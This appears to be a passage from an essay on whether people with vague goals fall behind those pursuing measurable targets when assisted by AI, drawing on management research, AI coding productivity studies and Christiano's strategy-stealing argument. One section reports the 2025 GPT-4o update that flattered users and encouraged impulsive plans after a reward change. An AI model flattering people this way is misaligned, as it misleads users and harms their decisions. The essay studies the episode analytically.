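Ordóñez and colleagues collected cases in which a target damaged the organisation that set it. In the early 1990s, Sears told its car repair staff to bring in $147 an hour. They met the quota by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs, and the chairman eventually admitted that the goal-setting process had contributed to this. Enron paid executives large bonuses for meeting revenue targets, even in its final days, while it was making too little profit to survive.

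Ford wanted its new small car, the Pinto, to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the car went on sale with a fuel tank that could ignite in a collision. When executives discovered the danger, they calculated that lawsuits would be cheaper than fixing the design. Ordóñez and colleagues put the number of deaths at 53.

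Locke and Latham objected strongly in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), accusing the critics of relying on anecdotes. They accepted that people with specific goals had misreported their results more often in one experiment, but asked whether this finding was typical. They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

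The critics replied the same year in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. They agreed that the cheating result wasn't typical, but said this was because so few experiments gave people a chance to cheat. They added another anecdote. In 2002 General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and wanted 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29 on them, and the company offered interest-free loans to win customers. It lost money on each vehicle, never reached the target, and filed for bankruptcy in June 2009.

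Locke and Latham are right that we can't learn from such stories how often targets do harm. The critics chose them because they ended badly, and nobody counted the companies whose sales quotas worked well. General Motors also had many other problems. But the cases support Ngo's view that competition can hurt an organisation that chases a crude metric.

The Enron, General Motors and Ford Pinto cases offer the brother less reassurance. Enron and General Motors would have done better to aim at profit, which is also measurable, so competition in those cases favoured a better measurable target over a worse one. The Pinto case is closer to what optimists hope for, because Ford neglected safety and its own reputation, and suffered for it. But Ford felt the damage partly through lawsuits, which put a price on what it had ignored.

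The harm sometimes takes longer to appear. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a comparison which found that companies that reported earnings more often were better at meeting analysts' expectations but invested less in research and development. Such a company can look successful for years before anyone notices that it has failed to develop new inventions.

### Vague agencies and purposeful firms

Many government agencies have broad missions and no profit to aim at, so they offer a different test. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, measured several kinds of ambiguity in agencies' goals and compared them with a 2000 survey of federal employees. These included "directive" ambiguity, where staff could turn the mission into quite different instructions, and "evaluative" ambiguity, where they could judge progress in quite different ways.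 Agencies with more of either kind scored worse on all four measures of performance: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work.

Directive ambiguity is close to what makes the brother's goal vague, and evaluative ambiguity is close to what makes it hard to measure. Chun and Rainey linked each kind to worse performance. They also linked ambiguity about which goals come first to less effective management, but didn't report the same pattern for the other three performance measures.

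The comparison can't show that ambiguity caused the trouble. An agency that tries to reduce homelessness may have vaguer goals than one that issues passports, but it has a harder job. The performance scores also came from employees, and people who think their agency is badly run may rate it low on everything.

Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, followed up with measures that didn't depend on employees' opinions. He examined 767 federal programmes and recorded, for example, whether their goals came with specific targets and dates. Programmes with more ambiguous goals got lower ratings from the Office of Management and Budget, which assesses federal spending for the president. Across 97 agencies, those with more ambiguous goals also tended to meet a smaller share of them.

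This is somewhat circular, because an agency can more easily show that it met a goal if the goal has a number and a date. The brother would score badly on Jung's measure even in a very good year. It is still some evidence about selection, since the people who allocate money often see ratings like these. But agencies don't compete for customers, and a legislature can fund a vague mission for decades because voters care about it.

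Firms with broad aims can do well. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) used survey answers from 456,666 employees of 429 listed American companies, collected over six years. It measured a firm's sense of purpose by how strongly its staff agreed with statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". On its own, purpose had no relationship with financial results.

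Then they separated two kinds of purposeful firm. In one kind, employees also described a friendly workplace with a family feeling. In the other, employees also said that managers made their expectations clear and knew where the organisation was going and how to get there. Firms that combined purpose with clear management later had better accounting results and share returns. A portfolio of their shares returned up to 7.6% a year more than its risk would predict.

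The pattern came from middle managers and salaried professionals. Answers from senior executives, sales staff and hourly workers didn't predict performance. That makes it less likely that financial success was making everyone feel better about their work, because executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most on results, should have felt it first. Gartenberg and colleagues still describe the relationship as an association, since some other quality of these firms could explain both their clarity and their profits.

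Managers can be clear, in this survey's sense, about a purpose whose achievement nobody could measure. For example, the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, a business worth billions of dollars, to show that it was serious about its customers' health. Staff learned something definite from that decision about what the company would and wouldn't do, although "promoting health" remained as hard to measure as before. The brother did much the same when he decided that bedtimes mattered to him.

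The high share returns may also mean that investors had undervalued these firms. If investors had fully recognised the firms' strengths, they would already have bid up the shares, and later returns would have been ordinary. Perhaps people outside a company are slow to notice an advantage they can't easily measure. If so, a firm with a broad purpose may do well and still find it harder to raise money than it should.

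### What changes when the worker is a willing AI

People work harder for a specific goal than for a general request, which explains a good part of the 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviation advantage Locke and Latham found. An intent-aligned assistant doesn't need a number to make it try. The brother's assistant won't slack off because he asked it to do its best, or stop early as the cab drivers did, so we can't use Locke and Latham's figures to estimate his sister's lead over him.

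AI that tries to do what we want should also prevent some of the damage that targets do. The chairman of Sears wanted more revenue, but presumably didn't want his staff to deceive customers. An assistant working for him would have understood this without being told, and could have warned him that honest repairs wouldn't bring in $147 an hour. An assistant working for a mechanic might have been less helpful to the chairman, because the mechanic had a quota to meet.

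This second change mostly benefits people like the sister. In human organisations, the risk of a failure like Sears's or Enron's limits how hard a sensible owner pushes a crude target. If the sister's assistant reliably notices when a target is producing results she wouldn't like, she can push harder and lose less. Ngo's objection, that chasing a metric can make an organisation lose, gets weaker as assistants get better at understanding what their principals want the metric to achieve.

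Other findings may carry over better. Staff in an agency with evaluative ambiguity can't easily learn from experience, because they disagree about which projects worked. A thousand copies of one assistant might agree about which projects worked and still have no way to find out whether they're right. It's harder to predict whether the proofreading result will carry over. People have limited attention, while an AI can check for grammar, content and much else at once. But when its computing budget is limited, it will have to choose what to work on first, and it's easy to choose by a number.

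### A company that ordered twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the main version) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

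The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. AI doesn't account for all of that rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April.

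The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. He and colleagues estimated the average effect of adoption in several ways and got results ranging from about 14% to 42%. They consider their results closer to the best case than to the industry average because the company had unusually good conditions, including no limit on its AI budget.

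Developers' output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and kept rising as that developer used it more. The target may have persuaded people to start, since many developers adopted a new tool around the time of the announcement. But this is weak evidence that a precise target gets more done, because the company might have gained nearly as much by handing out the tools and asking people to do their best.

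He and colleagues checked whether developers had reached the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one extra day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. So developers were producing more, though He and colleagues note that they didn't measure what the added code was worth.

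The company got more code, but people checked less of it, which may not have been what the chief technology officer wanted. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Those percentages understate the change, because the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310 that replaced them. Reviewers were commenting on more code than before, but the amount without any human comment had roughly quadrupled. Catalini and colleagues would expect this when AI makes work cheaper to produce and people can't verify it fast enough to keep up.

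It may have done no harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures wouldn't detect slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair in three years. The extra output counted towards the target immediately, while no comparable measure tracked any loss of understanding.

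### More software, but no more people using it

He and colleagues had no data on whether the company's customers were happier or its profits higher. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring such outcomes by following software from the writing of the code to its use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

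They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version the developer has packaged for users.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
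| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would think AI had transformed the business, but counting releases would show a smaller, though still useful, improvement. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready to launch. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI output would be no use without more human effort.

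A simplified version of one stage shows how severe a limit this is. Let $X$ be the work arriving from the stage before and $H$ the human effort at this stage. Set both to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight, which is an invented simplification. The output is then

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If the incoming work doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the incoming work becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26%. The developers would gain more from a little extra time for reviewing than from any further improvement in writing code.

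Even the extra releases didn't clearly lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, with sharp increases in the Apple and Chrome stores and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them didn't reach even a modest audience. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't grow as fast as new releases.

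People may not have wanted the extra apps, or they may not have found them yet. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take months to ship and that agents working alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the gap could close with time. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where the results may be better.

For now, these results favour Ngo's view over Christiano's. Developers have produced far more of what is easiest to count, and users have largely ignored the increase. A company that made "more apps" its goal would have hit its target without gaining much to reinvest. The sister is in a stronger position because her target is revenue itself. If customers ignore her new pastries, she will see it in her figures by the end of the week, and her assistant will try something else.

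### The update that flattered people

The companies that build AI assistants are principals too, with their own targets. Most say they want their products to be good for people, which is a vague goal, but they also measure how often people use those products and whether they like them. In spring 2025, OpenAI had to choose between these measurements and other evidence about whether its product was good for people.

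On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

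OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure, for example, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users, which may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

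A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and while the main signal still has most of the weight.

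Neither OpenAI nor its users had asked for a flatterer, so the model's flattery was an alignment failure, which both camps set aside. The decision to release the model is more relevant here because people made it. Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression.

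OpenAI released an update because its numbers were good, despite a few experts' unfavourable impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts had noticed a real problem that they couldn't measure. We would expect a company to decide this way from Christiano's argument, although OpenAI didn't say that pressure from a rival played any part.

The mistake lasted only a few days, though, which is some evidence for the optimists' view. The flattery was obvious once hundreds of millions of people were using the model. A subtler version might have lasted much longer, because users' ratings of each conversation wouldn't have reflected the slow harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

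OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for flattery before each launch, give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions, and let some users who wanted to give feedback try new models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. Keeping this commitment will sometimes mean giving up a measurable gain for a goal OpenAI can't quantify, which will be hardest when a competitor has just released something popular.

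### Engagement, and paying for results

OpenAI's trials with users track how people use a new model, as well as their ratings and which of two answers they prefer. Usage is a tempting target for any company that sells subscriptions, because it can be measured daily and often predicts who will renew. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the flattering update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

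Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than short-term satisfaction. Someone who enjoyed a month of flattery may feel differently after a year if he has quit his job on the model's advice. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and it takes longer to measure, so a developer that relies on it will have fewer results to learn from. It might also miss some harms, because a person who has come to prefer his chatbot to his friends might still report being very satisfied.

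OpenAI also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. The brother could then ask for an assistant that disagrees with him, but someone else could ask for one that flatters them. Just over half the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose a flattering assistant when they could. A company competing for both kinds of customer has little reason to discourage either choice.

How AI companies charge also matters. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for one of its coding tools by the amount of text the AI processed, so the seller earned more when developers used the tool more, whether or not their work became more valuable. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on the tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7, so spending on the tool per pull request rose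 more than tenfold.

Some companies that sell AI for customer service charge for each query it resolves. This seems fairer, but it is hard to decide what counts as resolved. Suppose a seller gets $1 whenever a customer ends a conversation without asking for a human. Out of 1,000 customers, the AI helps 700, another 100 give up in frustration, and the rest ask for a human. The seller earns $800. If it hides the button for reaching a human and 50 more people give up, it earns $850. The buyer can guard against this by surveying customers a week later, but has to pay for the survey and trust the answers.

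A developer could not charge the brother by how much he flourishes. It could charge him for each chapter he finishes or each evening he keeps free, but it would then have a reason to improve its assistant at exactly those things. A flat monthly fee would avoid this, for the same reason that a fixed wage keeps a contractor from neglecting unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But the developer would then earn the same from him however much the assistant helped, as long as he didn't cancel. His sister can pay a developer a share of any extra revenue its assistant brings in, and both sides can check the amount in the accounts.

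## Can a principal with a vague goal keep up by gathering resources first?

The brother took a year to work out what flourishing meant to him, but his assistant could have been growing his money in the meantime. On the first day, he could have told it to make him as much money as possible, keep him in control of the money, and let him decide later what to use it for. He could have followed the assistant's progress in his bank balance.

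Such an assistant collects what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning money, power or other resources that people can decide how to use later. If gathering it works as well for undecided people as for everyone else, the selection argument is much weaker, because not knowing what you want would no longer slow you down. The instruction is nearly as precise as the sister's. The part about control is less precise, since a healthy balance doesn't show whether he could still get the money out or which decisions he has signed away to investors.

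### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano set out the idea in 2019 with an example. Suppose AI that doesn't share human goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The AI knows exactly what it wants and people don't, but Christiano thought people could still hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. They could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's way of gaining influence. None of the 100 competitors would have an advantage, so each should expect 1% of the influence.

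Gathering resources first works only if people who haven't settled their goals can use every strategy for gaining influence. This condition is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from proofs that the second player in some board games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy.

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose a coalition contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for some whole number $k$ above 1, and knows how its opponents will play. Taylor proved that it can then expect at least $(k-1)/k$ of the total. For example, a coalition with 75% of the players can split into three teams, each as large as the opposition, and have each team follow the opposition's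 plan. Four equal teams with the same plan should expect a quarter each, so the coalition can expect three quarters.

The theorem doesn't protect minorities. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on one number out of 1,000, everyone else together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize. A commenter showed that even a coalition just short of two thirds may be unable to secure more than half. So people with vague goals can rely on this result only while they hold at least half of the resources, and it would be little use to them after a century of falling behind.

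Real competitors also start from different positions. The sister already has the shop next to the station, so her brother can't copy her by opening one there. Taylor suggests that players should copy each other's ways of turning a situation into resources, but says it isn't obvious how to do this. In Christiano's account, the brother's assistant would be as good as his sister's at searching for opportunities, and would find the ones open to him without watching and imitating a rival.

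Christiano thought the most likely reason for the assumption to fail was that people might not be able to align AI at all. That doesn't apply to the siblings, because both of their assistants are trying to do what they want.

### Helping someone who hasn't chosen a goal

Researchers have trained simple assistants to increase a person's control over the future without working out what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures control by how strongly a person's action $a$ affects the later state of the world $s^+$:

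$$I(a;s^+) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid a)}{P(s^+)}\right]$$

If the brother is equally likely to choose any of eight actions, and each reliably leads to a different future, he has 3 bits of control. With only four such actions, he has 2 bits.

In one test, based on the video game *Overcooked*, the assistant carried ingredients for a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen. The cook and assistant scored 91 points together. The cook scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goal. This suggests that guessing a goal badly can be worse than not guessing, though the test involved no real people.

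*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach with 18 programmers. The assistant writes code that a language model can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. The programmers preferred it to a more conventional assistant 78% of the time, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. An assistant could likewise do the brother's tax return and stop when it got to the writing residency.

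But keeping someone's options open can conflict with what he wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who can go to fewer places on holiday after having a child. By its measure they may have less control, and an assistant that aimed only to preserve control would have advised the brother against having his children. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that this kind of measure has no clear connection to people's ability to reach goals, and proposes one based on the goals they might have. That would help exclude options nobody cares about, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because being a devoted father still rules out other lives the brother might have wanted.

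Expanding one person's options can also reduce another's. In 106 of the 110 simulated layouts in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximised its user's control reduced a bystander's. Giving equal weight to both people's control increased the bystander's in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. If the brother refuses for years to say whether he and his wife are staying in the same town, she is in the bystander's position.

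### Where vague goals are harder to copy for

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several bear on vague goals. One is that if large groups work together much better when they pursue a numerical target, the world may end up optimising long-run versions of short-term metrics, whatever the individuals in those groups want. He considered this a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment, because institutions are still much weaker than people in the relevant sense and will probably stay that way for a while. He would worry about it more if alignment weren't a problem, which both camps here assume.

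People also find it easier to cooperate when they can state their goals. The owners of two bakery chains can merge and split the profits 60–40, but two foundations with different ideas of a flourishing town would need a joint board and some way to settle arguments. Christiano didn't expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to cooperate. Gathering resources first helps, because foundations that are only investing for now can also split their returns 60–40 and leave the argument about flourishing until it is time to spend the money.

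Christiano was less sure about persuasion. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to values with many parts and exceptions, and people with subtle values can't copy that advantage. He wanted people to change their minds when they heard good arguments, but he wouldn't be reassured if someone had found the winning argument by brute-force search. He thought this problem with persuasion mattered more than the risk of rivals manipulating the people an AI works for, because it could do harm before AI became very powerful.

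Putting off the decision makes both risks worse for the brother. If his assistant will eventually do whatever he decides, anyone who wants his money only has to change his mind, and he has promised to keep it open for years. Christiano notes that people can protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but that many wouldn't accept that restriction. The brother shouldn't accept it either, because he wants to be close to his family.

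### Some of flourishing can't wait

The last item on Christiano's list is that people care about things besides their long-term influence. In his example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI could then end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

He thought this advantage would arise only once. Suppose the siblings start with equal wealth, and the brother puts half of his into a fund and lives on the returns from the other half. If the fund grows as fast as his sister's money, her share of their combined wealth rises to about two thirds and then stops. If he instead spent 2% of all his wealth each year, as in the earlier example of the long holidays, her share would keep rising. With her wealth growing at 10% a year and his at 8%, her share would pass two thirds after about 38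 years.

Christiano doubted that spending on the present would matter much overall, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering resources. He said he wasn't confident of this. Dai found the argument too glib, because if people would on reflection have cared much more about the distant future, even a single loss of influence could deprive them of a great deal.

For the brother, this failure matters more than the others, because much of what he wants can't wait. He can put off the novel while he gathers resources, but his daughter will be six for only one year. If he gathers resources until he is 60 and then decides that flourishing meant being around while his children were small, no amount of money will help. He has to spend time and money on them now, so he needs some view now of what flourishing is.

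AI could reduce the income the brother gives up for those evenings, though. Carlsmith distinguishes the values that direct work from the labour that carries it out. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents' values direct the guard's work. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive at almost everything in the long run. If the brother's assistant earns nearly all of his money, he loses little by being home at six. He would still need some savings for it to work with, and someone who lives on wages might have none.

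In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argued that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more of the money, and people who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence for that instead of winning today. On this view, people's influence depends on whether they want things now or later, whether or not anyone can measure those things. A foundation that wants its town to be wise in 200 years could gain a lot of influence, while a father who wants to be home for bedtime loses it. Christiano concluded that altruistic values would win out, because people's long-term preferences are mostly altruistic. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

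Years of gathering resources may also change what people want. In the 2013 essay, Christiano observed that organisations which value growth for its own sake grow easily, while those that want growth as a means to something else struggle to expand without compromising their values. A foundation also has to hire new staff, whose values gradually replace the founders'. After 20 years of watching his fund grow, the brother might sincerely prefer a larger fund to a finished novel. An assistant can show him what he wrote on the first day, but he could reasonably reply that he has changed his mind.

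The spread of farming may be the largest example of people copying a strategy and losing what they wanted to protect. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farmers could feed more people from the same land and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it, even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed. Hunter-gatherers could move away, die or take up farming themselves. Those who took up farming kept some land but gave up the way of life they might have wanted it for. Assadi also warns that if competition changes what people value, a later chance to choose freely comes too late to protect what they valued before.

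### An assistant that lets people make mistakes

Dai doubted that an assistant could compete while deferring to the person it worked for. People plan badly for the long term. If an assistant goes along with their mistakes, it will do much worse than a system that understands their real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, and rivals will exploit the errors. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the AI is getting better positions, but can only respond by letting another AI choose every move.

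Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than telling the assistant to start a car company because car companies were said to be profitable. The person would ask it to make money and keep that money under his control, and the assistant would choose how. It should interpret words like "control" according to what the person would prefer on reflection, since people can't always tell whether they are in control. If the person expected his rivals' resources to be more useful than his own, the assistant would serve him better by gathering what they were gathering. Even an assistant that understood nothing about him could look for plans that help with many different long-term goals.

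Dai suspected that Christiano was switching between two meanings of "preferences", using narrow ones to argue that assistants would be safe and much broader ones to argue that they could compete. Christiano denied this, saying that the narrow learner from his earlier essay was meant as a step in building a more capable assistant and probably wouldn't be competitive enough for strategy-stealing by itself. This makes the optimists' task harder, because the assistant that corrects only errors the brother would recognise is the easiest to trust with his life, but he would need a more independent one to keep up with his sister.

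Dai's rival is an AI that answers to nobody, but the sister's assistant, like her brother's, answers to a human. She can ignore its good advice and open a shop in the wrong town. While her brother is only gathering money, he can judge his assistant by the profits, just as she does. Judging it is harder when he has to check whether the money came with conditions that rule out something he may later want, because he doesn't yet know what to check for.

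### Rivals who enjoy the race

Suppose two bakery chains each stay open until midnight only because the other does. Both owners would rather close at six, so both would gain from an agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people escape many traps like this one, including arms races.

He is more worried about competitors who value the race for its own sake. His extreme example is a "locust-like" value system that cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something wouldn't copy this. They also couldn't bargain with the rival for restraint, because it wants to burn galaxies.

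A milder rival might be a bakery owner who wants to have the most shops in the country and will reinvest every penny until she dies. Both siblings are at the same disadvantage against her. The sister's target is measurable, but she presumably wants the revenue for something, and she will lose ground as soon as she starts spending it on that.

Carlsmith also gives more ordinary examples, such as people who won't lie or steal to win and people who have frail people to protect. Agents that reflect less may also have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A rival who never asks what his life is for saves the year that the brother spent on that question.

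Carlsmith doesn't claim that good values must lose. He admits that choosing the most awkward rival imaginable is slightly unfair, since real competition may never produce one. Agents with bad values can also have scruples that hold them back. A commenter on the talk thinks that defending resources in space will probably be easier than seizing them, and estimates that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose about 20% of the future's value.

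An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If people who want to flourish own a shrinking share of the world, companies will put less effort into helping them.

### Changing the rules instead

Christiano points out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it. If most people in a town want to be home for their children's bedtime, they can vote for the shops to close at six, and no bakery will lose evening customers to another. The rule also binds an owner who enjoys competing and would never agree to close early.

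Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, discusses such limits in a future where single-minded competitors displace "eudaemonic" agents, who still make time for things like friendship, art and parenting. The eudaemonic agents might die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because of all the good they could have done with the rest of the wealth.

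He gives three reasons not to rely on the market to prevent it. Powerful competitors might steal from the others or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Some eudaemonic agents might turn into single-minded ones, with too few changing back. Finally, millions of people may want the distant future to contain flourishing lives, but each can leave it to the others to pay for them. This last problem affects anyone who wants humanity to become wiser, but it doesn't affect the brother's own evenings, because he gets the benefit himself.

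Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, so that people can still use the more efficient methods where they bring the greatest returns. Christiano likewise suggests that a majority could tax savers to recover some of the influence it lost by spending on the present. But if the brother gathers resources first, the tax would fall on him too, because a tax office can't easily tell someone who is saving in order to flourish later from someone who just likes saving.

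Limits also have to be fairly precise to work. Inspectors can check whether a shop closed at six, but they could hardly enforce a law that employers must leave workers enough time to flourish. So even people who agree to protect a vague goal will probably have to use measurable proxies, and change the rules when businesses find ways around them.

A town that limits its bakeries may lose trade to the next town. Bostrom argues that the same thing happens at every level, so a country that holds back for the sake of flourishing will lose ground to one that doesn't, and may even give up its policy early because it expects to lose. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a widely shared and reliably enforced moral code.

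Assadi thinks a world government is one of three things that could, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future. Defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals, or independent states might coordinate well enough without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. Countries also limited the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

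If competition is sure to decide the future unless we get a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, then the chance that competition decides it is at least the chance that we get none of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world government has a 30% chance, strong coordination has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage has a 40% chance if there is neither. The chance of getting none of them is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%. Assadi doesn't assume that a future decided by competition would be bad, only that almost nobody would have chosen it.

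Carlsmith worries that limits on competition could lead to oppression, stagnation and a world where nobody can try anything new, and he compares the likely abuses to those of guilds and monopolies. For example, the sister might support six o'clock closing mainly because it keeps out a newcomer who would have baked at night. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values.

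People who care about more than measurable goals probably make up a large majority today, especially if we include those who, like Pichai in Hubinger's example, care about both kinds of goal. They could pass such limits more easily now than after decades of falling behind. But they would have to agree to them while competition was still making most of them richer.
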